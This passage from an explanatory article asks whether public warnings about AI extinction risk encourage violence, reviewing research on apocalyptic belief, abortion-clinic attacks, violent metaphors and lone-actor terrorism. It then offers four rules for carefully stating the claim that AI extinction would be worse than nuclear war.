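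Mowshowitz also complains that when people who issue warnings say violence doesn't work, critics unfairly accuse them of being willing to use it if it did. He explains that people stress the practical point because it is less obvious. But they can easily make both points. Violence against AI developers is wrong, and it would not stop AI development, because their companies and rivals would carry on.

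### Apocalyptic belief and violence

There is very little direct evidence about whether warnings that AI could cause human extinction make people violent. The closest research is about other beliefs and gives neither side much support.

Many people believe that the end is near, and hardly any of them attack people. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 39% of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times, a share equivalent to about 100 million people. Tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, most of them went back to ordinary life or joined other churches.

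Some apocalyptic groups have killed people, however. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader predicted a world war, murdered more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, compared several violent groups in her 2000 book *How the Millennium Comes Violently*. She found that outsiders had attacked some of the groups, others were failing at their own projects, and others had a revolutionary ideology. So apocalyptic belief may contribute to violence, but other conditions have to be present too. Her cases are mostly close-knit religious communities, so they are a poor guide to how a young man reading about AI on the internet might act.

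The abortion debate in the United States is a closer parallel, and Mowshowitz mentions that another writer has drawn it. Millions of people say that abortion is murder, and nearly all of them reject violence. Even so, opponents of abortion have killed at least eleven people in attacks on clinics and doctors since the early 1990s. Nobody knows how many of those killings would have happened if the language of the public argument had been milder.

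The best experimental evidence comes from a 2014 study by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe, in which people saw political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as fighting for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This supports Mowshowitz's advice about tone, but the study measured opinions rather than attacks, and it didn't test forecasts of disaster.

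Mental illness complicates the question further. A 2015 study by Emily Corner and Paul Gill found a history of mental illness in about a third of 119 terrorists who had acted alone, a far higher share than among members of terrorist groups. If the suspect was psychotic in April, as his lawyer says, fear of AI may have shaped a crisis that would have happened anyway. Mowshowitz also points out that nobody knows whether the discussion on PauseAI's server influenced the man or whether he joined the server because he already felt that way.

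Some of the hostility comes from people who don't fear extinction. The worst reaction Mowshowitz saw was in the comments on an Instagram post, where members of the public cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction. He also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against him. Warnings about AI can't explain why political violence in America had been attracting more attention for several years before the attack.

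We can't conclude that the effect is zero. Suppose that 10 million people come to expect extinction by AI, and that the belief leads one in a million of them to attack somebody. The resulting ten attacks would be terrible for the victims and for the cause. But a survey of 10,000 believers would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the attackers, so researchers could easily miss an effect of that size.

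The evidence is too weak to justify asking people to hide a danger they sincerely believe in, but it is reasonable to ask them to choose their words carefully, because this takes very little effort and might prevent an attack.

### How to state the claim

Anyone who wants to make the lesser-evil claim in public can avoid most of the misunderstandings by following four rules.

1. Name the assumption. "If AI killed everyone" is very different from "if someone builds advanced AI". The claim also assumes that some people survive the war and recover.
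2. Give the probability, with a date and a condition. "A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 if governments do nothing" can be compared with other estimates. "AI will kill us all" can't, and it suggests a certainty that few experts have.
3. Say which of the four statements you mean, whether a ranking, the acceptance of a risk, a threat or a call for war. If you mean a risk, say roughly how large it is and who would use nuclear weapons first. Yudkowsky's "some risk" could mean one in a thousand or one in three.
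4. Say what does not follow, and say it in the same breath. People may quote a shocking sentence without the paragraph that qualifies it.

A statement that follows these rules might read: "If AI killed everyone, that would be worse than a nuclear war that left survivors who could rebuild. I think there is about a 10% chance of extinction by AI this century on our present course. I'm only comparing two outcomes. I don't want anyone to start or threaten a nuclear war, and nothing I've said justifies violence against people who work on AI."

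That is much duller than the tweet and harder to turn into a headline. It also gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the 10% figure or the assumption that the survivors would rebuild.

Asking how many people are allowed to die to prevent AI turns a comparison of outcomes into a question about permission. A speaker who is asked this should separate the two before giving any number.

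A short post or broadcast interview often has no room for all this, and then it is better to leave the comparison out. Ngo thinks it isn't dishonest to decide that a statement would take too much effort to explain properly. Omitting it loses little, because the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on whether a nuclear war would be better.
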